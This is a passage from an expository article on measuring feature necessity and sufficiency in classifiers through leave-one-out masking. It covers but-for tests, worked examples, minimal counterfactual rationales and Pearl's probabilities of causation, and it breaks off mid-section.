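# Measuring Feature Necessity and Sufficiency by Leave-One-Out Masking

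## What does it mean for a feature to be necessary or sufficient for a prediction?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as emails into spam and legitimate mail. Most classifiers now learn their behaviour from data, and the resulting model usually has too many internal numbers for anyone to tell from them why it made a given prediction. Researchers can still change one part of the input, run the model again and compare the two outputs. In leave-one-out masking, they do this systematically, removing the information in each part of the input in turn, keeping everything else, and recording how the output changes. They usually report the findings as claims that some part of the input was necessary or sufficient for the prediction, and both terms need careful definition.

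### From features to a predicted class

A trained classifier is a fixed function *f* from features to class probabilities. A feature is any unit of the input that an experimenter can change separately, such as a word in a sentence, a patch of an image or a column in a table. For instance, a hate speech detector takes the words of a post and returns, say, 0.93 as the probability that the post is hateful.

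Estimating a probability and making a decision are separate problems. *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, part of the manual for the software library scikit-learn, gives the example of estimating the chance of rain tomorrow and deciding whether to take an umbrella. To turn a probability into a predicted class, scikit-learn compares it with a decision threshold. For two classes the default threshold is 0.5, which may not suit the task, as scikit-learn's *Post-hoc tuning the cut-off point of decision function* warns.

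The threshold matters in masking experiments because a large change in probability can leave the predicted class the same, while a smaller one can change it. If masking one word lowers the detector's output from 0.97 to 0.60, the post still counts as hateful. In a borderline post, masking a word might lower the output only from 0.55 to 0.45, but this changes the class. So "the prediction changed" can mean that the probability changed or that the class did. Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, give a reason to care mostly about the class, which is that an explanation always contrasts what happened with some alternative. For example, a loan applicant probably wants to know why her credit score fell below the cut-off of, say, 700, rather than why it is exactly what it is.

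Her question is also about one prediction, and explaining one prediction differs from explaining the whole model. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) uses the example of a model that diagnoses flu. An explanation for one patient might list "sneeze" and "headache" as counting towards the diagnosis and "no fatigue" as counting against it. Another patient with the same diagnosis could get a different list. A feature that matters a great deal across the dataset may play no part in a particular case, and the reverse also happens.

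Explaining a single prediction can still reveal a fault in the whole model that test accuracy doesn't show. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it was right on 94% of held-out messages. But the explanation for one message showed that the prediction depended on words like "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

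They produced that explanation with LIME, a method that masks random subsets of the features, runs the classifier on each altered input, and fits a simple linear model to the results, counting altered inputs more heavily the closer they are to the original. The linear model's weight for each feature is that feature's attribution score. The other standard method is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. SHAP scores each feature by the change in the model's expected output when that feature's value becomes known, averaged over every order in which the features could be revealed. The scores and a baseline add up to the prediction.

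### Two readings of "important"

Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022) point out in *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* that calling a feature important supports two different expectations. When one of these methods gives a word a high score, a reader might expect that changing the word will change the prediction, which would make the word necessary. The reader might instead expect the prediction to stay the same as long as the word remains, however the rest of the sentence is edited, which would make the word sufficient.

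Their example is the sentence "I hate women", which a good hate speech detector should classify as hateful. Consider what the same detector should do with two altered sentences:

| Sentence | What happened to "women" | Correct prediction |
|---|---|---|
| I hate women | nothing (the original) | hateful |
| I hate oranges | changed, with the rest kept | not hateful |
| I live with two women | kept, with the rest changed | not hateful |

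Hate speech has to target a group of people, so the word "women" should be fairly necessary. Merely mentioning women is not hateful, so the word should have low sufficiency.

A detector can treat a word as sufficient when it shouldn't be, or as unnecessary when it should be necessary, and users see different errors in each case. If "women" is sufficient for a "hateful" prediction, the detector flags harmless posts by and about women. If the word is unnecessary, the detector is reacting to "I hate" alone and will also flag "I hate oranges". Balkır and colleagues found both faults among the six classifiers they trained. A single attribution score for "women" could be the same in both cases.

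The word "women" is only "fairly" necessary because the sentence is still hate speech if "Muslims" replaces it, so some changes to the word should not change the prediction. "I despise women" keeps the word but changes part of the rest, and it is still hateful. Necessity and sufficiency therefore come in degrees, and the degree depends on which alterations the experimenter tries.

The distinction also applies to data other than text, such as time series. In *Beyond Sufficiency* (2026), a set of signal segments is sufficient if the model makes the same prediction from those segments alone, and necessary if removing them changes the prediction.

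### The logical meaning and the causal one

Both words come from logic. A condition is sufficient for a result if the result holds whenever the condition does, and necessary if the result never holds without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* (2003) uses an elephant called Nellie as an example. If all elephants have trunks, then Nellie's being one is sufficient for her to have a trunk, and a trunk is necessary for her to be one. In logic, A is sufficient for B exactly when B is necessary for A.

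That logical rule works for definitions but not for causes. The encyclopedia borrows an example from the linguist James McCawley, "If you touch me, I'll scream". Touching is sufficient for screaming, so by the rule screaming is necessary for touching, even though the scream depends on the touch and not the reverse. Watson and colleagues make the same point about explanations of models. If *x* is a necessary cause of *y*, it does not follow that *y* is a sufficient cause of *x*. In a classifier, the output depends on the input, never the other way round.

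The causal meaning relies on a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened otherwise. Suppose Alice took an aspirin and her headache went away. The aspirin was necessary for her relief to the extent that she would still have the headache if she hadn't taken it. Lawyers call this the but-for test, because the outcome would not have happened but for the cause. In *Bostock v. Clayton County, Georgia* (2020), a ruling on employment discrimination, the U.S. Supreme Court explained how to apply the test: "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". This describes leave-one-out masking equally well.

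One event can have several but-for causes. The Court's example is a collision in which one driver ran a red light and the other failed to signal a turn. The accident would not have happened if either driver had avoided their mistake, so both mistakes are but-for causes, and neither driver can avoid liability by blaming the other. Similarly, a good detector should change its prediction for "I hate women" if "hate" becomes "like" or if "women" becomes "oranges". Two words can therefore both be fully necessary, and necessity scores, unlike SHAP scores, don't have to add up to a set total.

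Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, carry the but-for test over to classifiers. The value of a feature is a but-for cause of a prediction if changing that value alone, with every other feature held fixed, changes the prediction. They illustrate it with a toy model that has three features, each either 0 or 1. The model predicts class 1 when

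0.4*x*₁ + 0.1*x*₂ + 0.1*x*₃ ≥ 0.5

and class 0 otherwise. Only three inputs reach the threshold, and it's easy to flip each feature by hand:

| Input (*x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃) | Sum | Flips that change the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 0.6 | *x*₁ |
| (1, 1, 0) | 0.5 | *x*₁ or *x*₂ |
| (1, 0, 1) | 0.5 | *x*₁ or *x*₃ |

The value *x*₁ = 1 is always a but-for cause. The value *x*₂ = 1 is a but-for cause only when *x*₃ = 0, because when *x*₃ = 1 the prediction stays the same without *x*₂ = 1. So even in a model this small, a feature can be necessary for one prediction and unnecessary for another of the same class.

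In their definition, a feature's value is sufficient if setting the feature to it always produces the prediction, whatever values the other features take. No single feature in the toy model is sufficient. Even *x*₁ = 1 contributes only 0.4, so the prediction is class 0 if the other two features are 0. The pair *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = 1 is sufficient because together they reach 0.5 without the third feature. Mothilal and colleagues expect features that are strictly both necessary and sufficient to be rare in real models, so they measure the fraction of cases in which each condition holds.

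### Setting a feature and observing it

The but-for test involves an intervention, in which somebody sets the feature to a new value. Comparing predictions for existing inputs that happen to have the feature with predictions for those that lack it can give a different answer.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example "If Lambert was present, it was a good seminar." This could be true because Lambert's contributions liven up any discussion, or because Lambert can tell which seminars will be good and attends those without speaking. The attendance records would look the same in both cases, but bringing Lambert to a dull seminar would improve it only if the first explanation is right.

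Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, give a simple example of a feature that correlates perfectly with a model's output but has no effect on it. The model is *f*(*x*₁, *x*₂) = *x*₁, so it ignores *x*₂. In the data, each feature is 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, and *x*₂ always equals *x*₁. If we observe that *x*₂ = 1, we therefore know that the output is 1. But if we set *x*₂ to 1 ourselves and let *x*₁ vary as it normally does, the average output is still 1/2.

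This matters for SHAP because Lundberg and Lee defined its scores using the model's expected output after *observing* the known features. Under that definition, each feature gets 1/4 for the input (1, 1). If one sets the features instead, *x*₁ gets 1/2 and *x*₂ gets 0. Janzing and colleagues argued that setting the features is the right approach, and that SHAP's software had largely been doing so already, though its designers considered it an approximation to observing them.

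Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, reproduced the effect with American health survey records on 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but left out body mass index. Body mass index still received some credit in scores based on observation, because it correlates with features the model uses, but its scores based on intervention were zero.

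Two further experiments show that whether intervention or observation is better depends on the application. In the first, hypothetical applicants changed the features ranked highest by a loan-default model's explanation to the average value, and their predicted risk fell much faster when the ranking came from interventions. In the second, a simulated drug response depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and the observational ranking recovered more of the 40. A biologist looking for promising genes has little interest in which of several correlated genes a particular model uses, but a rejected loan applicant has to deal with the model that scored them. Necessity and sufficiency, as properties of a prediction, also concern a particular model, so intervention is the relevant procedure.

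Intervening is also unusually easy here, because anyone with access to a classifier can rerun it on an edited input, whereas nobody can rerun Alice's afternoon without the aspirin. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) adds that choosing the input freely requires no specific causal knowledge. But an edited input may be unlike anything in the data. In Janzing and colleagues' example, setting *x*₂ by hand produces combinations such as (0, 1), which never occur naturally, and a complicated model may behave erratically on such inputs.

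### The model's behaviour and the world's

Intervening on a model's input can show that a feature causes the prediction, but not that it causes the outcome in the world. *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with ice cream sales and drownings, which rise and fall together. A model trained on such data will predict more drownings when someone raises the ice cream figure and holds everything else fixed, even though ice cream sales don't cause drownings.

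Causation in the world can even run in the opposite direction from causation in the model. Flu causes sneezing, but in a diagnostic model the input "sneeze" is a cause of the output "flu". Janzing and colleagues therefore distinguish an object's true feature from the value entered into the algorithm. Only the entered value has to cause the output, so the experimenter can stay agnostic about everything outside the computer. *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) also sets real-world mechanisms aside and defines both properties by how a fixed, trained model responds to interventions on its input.

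This is the useful version of the question for someone checking a classifier. If an experiment showed that the word "Posting" was necessary for an "atheism" prediction, it would have found a defect in the classifier. The word's irrelevance to atheism would not count against that result.

Drawing conclusions about the world requires further assumptions, and Cheng and colleagues identified a set that suffices. The features must include every direct cause of the outcome and none of its effects. The model must reproduce the conditional probabilities in the data exactly, and the statistical dependences in the data must match the real causal structure. Under those conditions, a feature has a non-zero average effect on the prediction if and only if it is a direct cause of the outcome. The flu model violates the first condition because its features are symptoms, which are effects of the disease.

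## How does masking one feature at a time produce a score and a counterfactual rationale?

Leave-one-out masking (LOO) applies the but-for test to each feature of an input in turn. The experimenter only has to submit inputs and read the outputs, so the method also works on a classifier that a company offers as an online service and whose inner workings it keeps to itself. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems*, chose LOO for this reason. For text, the procedure is:

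1. Run the classifier on the full text *x*. Note the predicted class and record its probability, *f*(*x*).
2. Mask word *i*, for example by deleting it, and leave everything else alone. Call the result *x*₋ᵢ.
3. Run the classifier on *x*₋ᵢ and record the probability of the same class, *f*(*x*₋ᵢ).
4. Take the difference, *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*₋ᵢ). This is the word's attribution score.
5. Put the word back and return to step 2 with the next word.
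6. Rank the words by score.

A text of *n* words takes *n* + 1 runs of the model. Putting each word back before masking the next keeps the tests separate. Otherwise the fourth word would be scored in a sentence already missing three others.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A classifier estimates the probability that a film review is positive, and it predicts "positive" at 0.5 or above. For the review "The plot drags but the acting is superb" it returns 0.80. Deleting one word at a time gives these results:

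| Word masked | P(positive) | Drop in probability | Drop in log-odds | Does the class change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.80 | | | |
| superb | 0.30 | 0.50 | 2.23 | yes |
| acting | 0.76 | 0.04 | 0.23 | no |
| any of the other five | about 0.80 | about 0 | about 0 | no |
| drags | 0.93 | −0.13 | −1.20 | no |

The log-odds of a probability *p* are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which is 0 when *p* is 0.5 and 1.39 when *p* is 0.80.

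Without "superb", the probability falls below the threshold and the prediction becomes negative, so "superb" is a but-for cause of the positive prediction. The counterfactual rationale is that the classifier would have called the review negative without that word. "Acting" supports the positive prediction slightly, but the prediction stays positive without it.

"Drags" has a negative score because the classifier becomes more confident when it is masked. The word counted against the prediction, but the rest of the sentence outweighed it. If we rank the words from highest to lowest score, as Zhang and colleagues do, "drags" comes last, behind "the" and "is". Yet masking it moves the output about three times as far as masking "acting". Ranking by the absolute value of the score is a better way to find the words that affect the output most.

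The rationale also depends on the threshold. If a website counted every review at 0.25 or above as positive, the sentence would still be positive without "superb", and no single word would be necessary, even though the scores would be the same.

### Probability, log-odds or class

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, write the LOO score in a general form,

*a*ᵢ = *u*(*D*) − *u*(*D* without *i*),

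where *D* is the full set of features and *u* is whatever output the experimenter wants to explain. The obvious choice for *u* is the probability of one class, but log-odds can give a different ranking. A drop from 0.99 to 0.95 and a drop from 0.52 to 0.48 are both 0.04 in probability. In log-odds they are 1.65 and 0.16.

Log-odds are easiest to justify for a classifier such as logistic regression, which adds up one weight per word and converts the total into a probability. A word's log-odds score then equals its weight, whatever else the sentence contains, while its probability score shrinks as the other words push the prediction towards certainty. *Double Trouble* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2021) computes all its LOO scores in log-odds, using base-2 logarithms. In base 2, the drop for "superb" would be 3.22 instead of 2.23, and the ranking would stay the same.

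Log-odds require precise probabilities. Brom and Weigang (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, examined a commercial classifier that returns probabilities rounded to two decimals. Rounding can hide a word's effect when that effect is smaller than 0.01, and can turn 0.996 into 1.00, whose log-odds are infinite. None of the methods they tested gave reliable error bars for a single word's effect under this rounding.

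Recording only whether the class changed avoids the choice of units and matches the strict definition of necessity, but it discards a lot of information. In the invented review, "acting", "drags" and "is" all get the same result. The original probability isn't enough to predict that result, because Brom and Weigang found that a single typo could change a decision even when its probability was 0.9999.

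The experimenter also has to decide which class to follow. Zhang and colleagues follow the predicted class, whether or not it is correct. Other researchers follow the correct class, or a loss, a number that grows as the model's probability for the correct answer falls. The choice of class doesn't matter when the prediction is right. But when a two-class classifier is wrong, the two choices give probability scores with opposite signs, so a word that supports the mistaken prediction has a positive score for the predicted class and a negative one for the correct class.

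### Masking and flipping in text, images and tables

Masking removes a feature's information, while flipping substitutes a different real value. What each involves depends on the feature:

| Feature | Masking | Flipping |
|---|---|---|
| Word | delete "superb" or put in a marker for an unknown word | change "superb" to "dreadful" |
| Image patch | cover the patch with grey | paint grass where there was a ball |
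| Binary column | put in the column's average | change "has defaulted before" from 1 to 0 |
| Categorical column | put in "unknown" | change "renting" to "owning" |
| Numerical column | put in the mean or median | change an income of 30,000 to 45,000 |

Whether a word counts as necessary can depend on what replaces it, as with "women" in the hate speech example. Deleting "superb" makes the invented review negative, but replacing it with "good" might not.

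Binary columns are the simplest to flip, since each has only one other value, but they are harder to mask. A 0 in a column for past defaults means that the applicant has never defaulted, which is favorable information, not missing information. By contrast, in a column that records whether a word occurs in a document, 0 means that the word is absent, so masking and flipping are the same.

A categorical column with five possible values can be changed to four other values in each row. The experimenter can try all four and report the fraction that change the class. A numerical column may have too many values to try them all. For such columns, Mothilal and colleagues use software that searches for counterfactuals, and they restrict it to changing one column at a time. If the search finds a value that changes the class, such as an income that would have been enough for a loan, that value is more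 useful to the applicant than a score.

### Keeping one feature and masking the rest

The opposite test, leave-one-in, masks every feature except one and checks how much of the prediction remains. Covert and colleagues write the score as *u*({*i*}) − *u*({}), the output with only feature *i* minus the output with no features. Leave-one-in is much less common than LOO. Of the 26 explanation methods they compared, six remove individual features from the full input and one adds individual features to an empty input.

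Suppose the film-review classifier gives these results, which are again invented:

| Word kept | P(positive) | Change from empty text |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.52 | |
| superb | 0.96 | +0.44 |
| acting | 0.55 | +0.03 |
| drags | 0.10 | −0.42 |

"Superb" alone produces a positive prediction, so it passes both tests in this example. "Acting" alone also produces a positive prediction, but so does an empty text, because the classifier is slightly biased towards "positive" when it is given no words. Subtracting the output for the empty text removes this bias from the score for "acting".

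The score for "drags" is more negative here than in the LOO test, −0.42 against −0.13. In the full sentence, "superb" keeps the probability high whether or not "drags" is present, but here nothing counters "drags", so it determines the prediction. For a purely additive classifier such as logistic regression, the two tests would give the same score in log-odds, so a difference in log-odds indicates that a word's effect depends on the words around it. In this example, the LOO score for "drags" is −1.20 in log-odds and the leave-one-in score is −2.28.

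Leave-one-in only partly tests sufficiency, because it changes the other features in just one way, by masking them all. "Superb" might produce a positive prediction alone but not in "The trailer was superb but the film was a mess". One-word texts are also unlike the reviews such a classifier was trained on, so its output for them may be unreliable.

### From image patches to words

Masking single features predates the neural networks that made it popular. Pham and colleagues cite 2008 work by Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko as an early source. In 2014, Zeiler and Fergus, in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, applied it to a network that sorted photographs into 1,000 classes. To test whether the network located the object in a picture or relied on the surroundings, they covered one part of the picture at a time with a grey square and recorded the probability of the correct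 class.

The probability dropped sharply when the square covered the object, which indicated that the network was using the object itself. They also recorded the most probable class at each position, which for a picture of a Pomeranian was sometimes "tennis ball". *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes how moving the square in fixed steps, from left to right and top to bottom, produces a heat map of the important areas. It also mentions a variant from the same year that used random pixels instead of grey.

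Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, brought the method to neural networks for language. Their score uses the loss *S* = −log P(correct label). A word's importance is the relative increase in the loss when the word is missing,

(*S* without the word − *S*) / *S*,

which they average over the test examples that contain the word. (Their printed formula has the subtraction the other way round, which would make important words negative, but the scores they report are positive for important words.) In the invented film review, assuming that "positive" is the correct label, "superb" would score 4.4, "acting" 0.23 and "drags" −0.67.

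Li and colleagues began with language networks that represented each word as a list of 50 numbers, and they set one number at a time to zero. In networks that used GloVe, a public collection of such lists, the 31st number was by far the most important for almost every task. When they removed it and retrained the network, the 26th became the most important. When they removed both and retrained again, importance spread across most of the remaining numbers, and performance did not drop. A feature can therefore be important to a trained model's predictions even though another model could do the task equally well without it.

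For words, they used sentences from film reviews with five possible labels, from very negative to very positive. They compared a plain recurrent network, which reads a sentence word by word, with an LSTM, which has gates that control what it retains, and a Bi-LSTM, which reads in both directions. The networks were right on 45%, 50% and 53% of sentences respectively. All three gave more importance to words that express sentiment than to other words, but to very different degrees:

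| Word | Bi-LSTM | LSTM | Plain network |
|---|---|---|---|
| wonderful | 9.5 | 3.3 | 0.7 |
| greatest | 9.5 | 5.6 | 0.7 |
| worst | 7.7 | 4.7 | 1.0 |
| hated | 6.6 | 3.5 | 4.3 |
| disaster | 3.7 | 3.4 | 0.02 |

Li and colleagues suggest that the gates help the LSTMs focus on words that carry sentiment. That may be right, but dividing by the original loss also gives confident models higher scores. If masking a word lowers the probability of the correct label from 0.99 to 0.90, the score is 9.5. An equal drop from 0.60 to 0.51 gives a score of 0.32. So some of the gap between the networks could come from the LSTMs assigning higher probabilities to the correct labels.

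Some words had negative scores, meaning that the network did better without them. Since a loss can't fall below zero, the lowest possible score is −1, and a few words came close to it. "Revelatory" scored −0.90 for the Bi-LSTM in the negative review "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams". Masking the word removed 90% of the loss, which would be enough, for example, to raise the probability of the correct label from 0.10 to 0.79.

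Li and colleagues used these words to identify several patterns that confused the network. With "revelatory", the network had trouble with a concession, where a reviewer praises one thing in a film they dislike. Elsewhere, a normally negative word was part of a compliment, as in "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer". Irony and things that hadn't happened also confused the network, as when a reviewer kept thinking "i should be enjoying this". Words like "shame" misled it when they described the film's plot rather than its quality. A ranking that listed only the words supporting each prediction would have missed all of these patterns.

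### The smallest set of words that changes the class

Often no single word changes the class. If a review contains both "superb" and "wonderful", either may be enough to keep the prediction positive when the other is missing. The natural extension is to remove several words together and look for the smallest set that works. Li and colleagues state the problem as follows, where *e* is the text, *D* is the set of removed words, |*D*| is the number of words in it and *L* is the label that the model assigns:

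minimise |*D*| subject to *L*(*e* − *D*) ≠ *L*(*e*).

The solution is a counterfactual rationale, and for the invented film review it is just "superb". Finding it for a long text is much harder, because a text of 120 words has about 10³⁶ possible subsets. Li and colleagues therefore used reinforcement learning to train a second model, called a policy, to choose whether to keep or remove each word. The original classifier then labels what is left. If the label has changed, the policy receives a reward of 1/|*D*|, and otherwise it receives nothing. The reward is thus 0.5 for changing the label by removing two words, but 0.1 for doing so by removing ten. A small penalty for switching between keeping and removing within a sentence encourages the policy to remove whole phrases.

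Li and colleagues tested it on hotel reviews from TripAdvisor, where guests had rated the value, rooms, service and location separately from 1 to 5. The full collection had about 870,000 reviews, averaging 120 words each. Guests who like one thing about a hotel tend to like the rest, which would make it hard to tell whether a model had picked out the right passage. For each aspect, they therefore selected the 50,000 reviews in which its rating differed most from the others. A good rationale for a low rating of the rooms should consist of complaints about the rooms, even if the guest loved the location.

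The policy found phrases about the relevant aspect. It worked better for a memory network, a model that uses attention to weight words and sentences, than for a Bi-LSTM, where it had to remove more words and sometimes removed passages about other aspects. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the memory network is the better model. But they show only four sample reviews, which is not much evidence, and the policy could also have removed more words from the Bi-LSTM's input because it searched less well. The Bi-LSTM predicted the right rating for only 30% to 51% of reviews, depending on the aspect. Many of its rationales must therefore explain mistakes, which is legitimate because the search aims to change whatever label the model assigned.

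Martens and Provost had already proposed a similar explanation for documents, which *A Framework for Explainable Text Classification in Legal Document Review* (2019) describes as a minimal set of words whose removal changes the class. Their definition requires the set to be irreducible, meaning that removing only some of its words doesn't change the class. An irreducible set is easier to find than the smallest set. Suppose that removing "refund" changes an email's class, and so does removing "click" and "winner" together, though removing either one alone does not. Both sets are irreducible, but the one containing only "refund" is smaller. A document can therefore have several valid rationales, and a search that stops at the first will miss the others.

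*Explainable Image Classification with Evidence Counterfactual* (2020) applies the same definition to images, with segments of the picture in place of words. The explanation shows which segments mattered and adds the new class that the model predicts without them.

Repeated words need care in any such search. *Faithful and Robust Local Interpretability for Textual Predictions* (2023) considers a classifier that assigns a class only when every word on a list is present. Removing one listed word changes the class, but only if all its occurrences are removed. If "excellent" appears twice and "service" five times, the smallest set whose removal changes the class is both occurrences of "excellent". LOO would give every word in that document a score of zero if it deleted one occurrence at a time.

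### Current uses

LOO is still used with much newer models. Smetana, Neece and Khazanovich (2026), in *AISA*, apply it to classifiers that read workplace accident reports and assign standard codes for the event, its source, the injury and the part of the body. They delete each word in turn, run the shortened report through the classifiers again and highlight the words whose removal most lowers the probability of the predicted code. Each report gets four word rankings, one for each code, and a word can matter for several codes. They use the highlighting only to explore and interpret the predictions.

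Zhang and colleagues tested whether the top-ranked word stays the same after slight edits to the text, such as typos, synonyms, deleted words and changes of word order. They ran LOO on six classifiers before and after the edits, making 64,800 comparisons in total. Two of the classifiers were BERT and RoBERTa, relatively small models that researchers commonly adapt for classification, and the other four were large language models from the Qwen and Llama families. These large models have no fixed set of output classes, so Zhang and colleagues instructed them to classify the text, then used the probability each model assigned to each label as the next word.

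For BERT and RoBERTa, the top-ranked word changed in 47% of comparisons, even though the predicted class stayed the same in at least 99% of them. For the larger language models, it changed in about 12%. The smallest of these has more than 50 times as many parameters as RoBERTa, so the experiment can't separate the effect of size from that of design. Synonyms and paraphrases changed the top word in at most 3% of cases for both groups, while deleting words changed it in 83% of cases for the smaller models and 20% for the larger ones. Some of those changes are unavoidable, since deleting the top word always changes the ranking.

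Such instability caused problems at Workday, a personnel and finance software company where Zhang and colleagues work. The smaller models they used to screen records there were accurate enough, but auditors objected to the explanations because correcting a typo could change the reason given for flagging a record.

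## How are necessity and sufficiency turned into numbers?

A leave-one-out test on the predicted class gives a yes or no for one feature of one input. To call a feature 50% necessary, we need a set of cases and a condition to check in each. Researchers have picked different cases and conditions, so their scores for the same feature of the same model can range from 0 to 1.

The threshold model of Mothilal and colleagues is small enough to count every case by hand. With its features renamed *a*, *b* and *c*, it predicts class 1 when 0.4*a* + 0.1*b* + 0.1*c* is at least 0.5, and class 0 otherwise. Suppose that all eight possible inputs are equally likely and that the features don't affect each other:

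| Input (*a*, *b*, *c*) | Sum | Class | Class after flipping *a* | Class after flipping *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0, 1) | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1, 1) | 0.2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

We want to explain the prediction for (1, 1, 1). Flipping *a* changes the prediction and flipping *b* doesn't, so *a* is necessary by the leave-one-out test and *b* is not. Feature *c* has the same weight as *b* and gets the same scores.

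### Pearl's three probabilities

The dominant definitions come from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who published them in 1999 for causes in general, such as drugs or toxic chemicals. Tian and Pearl worked out how to estimate them from data in *Probabilities of Causation* (2013), which first appeared in 2000. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) still uses them as the standard definitions.

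Let *X* be a feature and *Y* the prediction, each either 0 or 1. *Y*(1) is the prediction after setting *X* to 1, and *Y*(0) is the prediction after setting *X* to 0. The vertical bar means "given that".

- Probability of necessity: PN = P(*Y*(0) = 0 | *X* = 1, *Y* = 1)
- Probability of sufficiency: PS = P(*Y*(1) = 1 | *X* = 0, *Y* = 0)
- Probability of necessity and sufficiency: PNS = P(*Y*(1) = 1 and *Y*(0) = 0)

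Suppose *X* is taking an aspirin and *Y* is relief from a headache. Among people who took aspirin and recovered, PN is the fraction who would still have a headache if they had not taken it. Among people who did not take aspirin and still have a headache, PS is the fraction whom aspirin would have cured. PNS is the fraction of all people who would recover with aspirin but not without it.

For feature *b*, the counting goes as follows:

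1. Two inputs have *b* = 1 and class 1, namely (1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 0). Setting *b* to 0 changes the class of (1, 1, 0) only, so PN is 1/2.
2. Three inputs have *b* = 0 and class 0, namely (1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 0). Setting *b* to 1 changes the class of (1, 0, 0) only, so PS is 1/3.
3. The other two features have four possible combinations. Only with *a* = 1 and *c* = 0 does the class depend on *b*, so PNS is 1/4.

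For *a*, all three inputs in class 1 have *a* = 1, and all three change class when we set it to 0, so PN is 1. All four inputs with *a* = 0 are in class 0, and setting *a* to 1 changes three of them, so PS is 3/4. PNS is also 3/4, because the class depends on *a* unless *b* and *c* are both 0.

No one of these numbers determines the other two, but Tian and Pearl give an equation that links them:

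PNS = P(*X* = 1, *Y* = 1) × PN + P(*X* = 0, *Y* = 0) × PS.

For *b*, this is 2/8 × 1/2 + 3/8 × 1/3 = 1/4, which agrees with the direct count.

Oddly, the definitions exclude the input being explained from PS. PS counts only inputs with neither *b* = 1 nor class 1, so it leaves out (1, 1, 1), which has both and counts towards PN. PS therefore measures how often adding *b* would change the prediction for other inputs, not whether *b* = 1 secures the prediction for (1, 1, 1).

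Pearl's probabilities are hard to estimate in medicine, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the aspirin. Tian and Pearl show that ordinary frequencies are enough under two conditions. People must receive the cause as if at random, and the cause must never prevent the outcome in anybody, a condition known as monotonicity. PNS is then the difference between two rates,

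PNS = P(*Y* = 1 | *X* = 1) − P(*Y* = 1 | *X* = 0).

Dividing this difference by P(*Y* = 1 | *X* = 1) gives PN, and dividing it by P(*Y* = 0 | *X* = 0) gives PS. Both conditions hold in the threshold model. The rate of class 1 is 1/2 when *b* = 1 and 1/4 when *b* = 0, so the difference is 1/4. PN is therefore 1/2 and PS is 1/3, as before.

Courts have relied on a similar calculation, often treating an exposure as the probable cause of a particular case of a disease when it more than doubles the disease's rate. Tian and Pearl confirm that PN must then exceed 1/2 if nothing else influences both the exposure and the disease. Without monotonicity, the calculation gives only a lower bound on PN, which may be much higher.

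PN and PS can be much higher than the difference in rates. For example, a model might predict 1 when exactly one of two features is 1. If all four inputs are equally likely, it predicts 1 half the time whether the first feature is 1 or 0, so the difference in rates is zero. But flipping that feature always changes the prediction, so PN and PS are both 1. With a classifier, we can avoid relying on the difference in rates by running it on both versions of each input and counting how often the prediction changes, as in the table.

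### What one leave-one-out test measures

Pearl's PN for *b* is the average result of leave-one-out tests on every input with *b* = 1 and class 1. The test on (1, 1, 1) contributes a 0 and the test on (1, 1, 0) contributes a 1. A single test therefore measures necessity at one input and is only a one-sample estimate of PN.

Galhotra, Pradhan and Salimi (2021), in *Explaining Black-Box Algorithms Using Probabilistic Contrastive Counterfactuals*, make the choice of points explicit. Their system, LEWIS, computes Pearl's probabilities within a context, which is a set of fixed feature values. An empty context gives a score for the whole population, fixing some features gives a score for a subgroup, and fixing all of them gives a score for an individual. In the threshold model, *b* has a necessity of 1/2 with an empty context, 0 among inputs with *c* = 1, and 1 among inputs with *c* = 0. The leave-one-out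 test on (1, 1, 1) gives the subgroup score of 0 because *c* = 1 there.

A single test also uses only one replacement, which matters when a feature has more than two possible values. In *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, Amgoud and Cooper (2026) use an invented classifier that picks an outing based on the temperature and a friend's favorite activity. When it is freezing and the friend likes reading, the classifier picks the cinema. Replacing reading with skiing changes the choice to the mountains, but replacing it with climbing doesn't change the choice. So "reading" is necessary or not depending on which replacement the experimenter tries. Averaging over both replacements gives a necessity score of 1/2.

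The size of a drop in probability is a different quantity from necessity, which depends on whether the predicted class changes. Deleting "superb" from the invented film review lowered the probability of "positive" by 0.50 and changed the class, so the word's necessity for that review and that replacement was 1, not 0.50.

### Alpha and beta

Mothilal and colleagues take their two measures from the computer scientist Joseph Halpern's work on partial explanations, which satisfy the conditions for necessity and sufficiency only some of the time:

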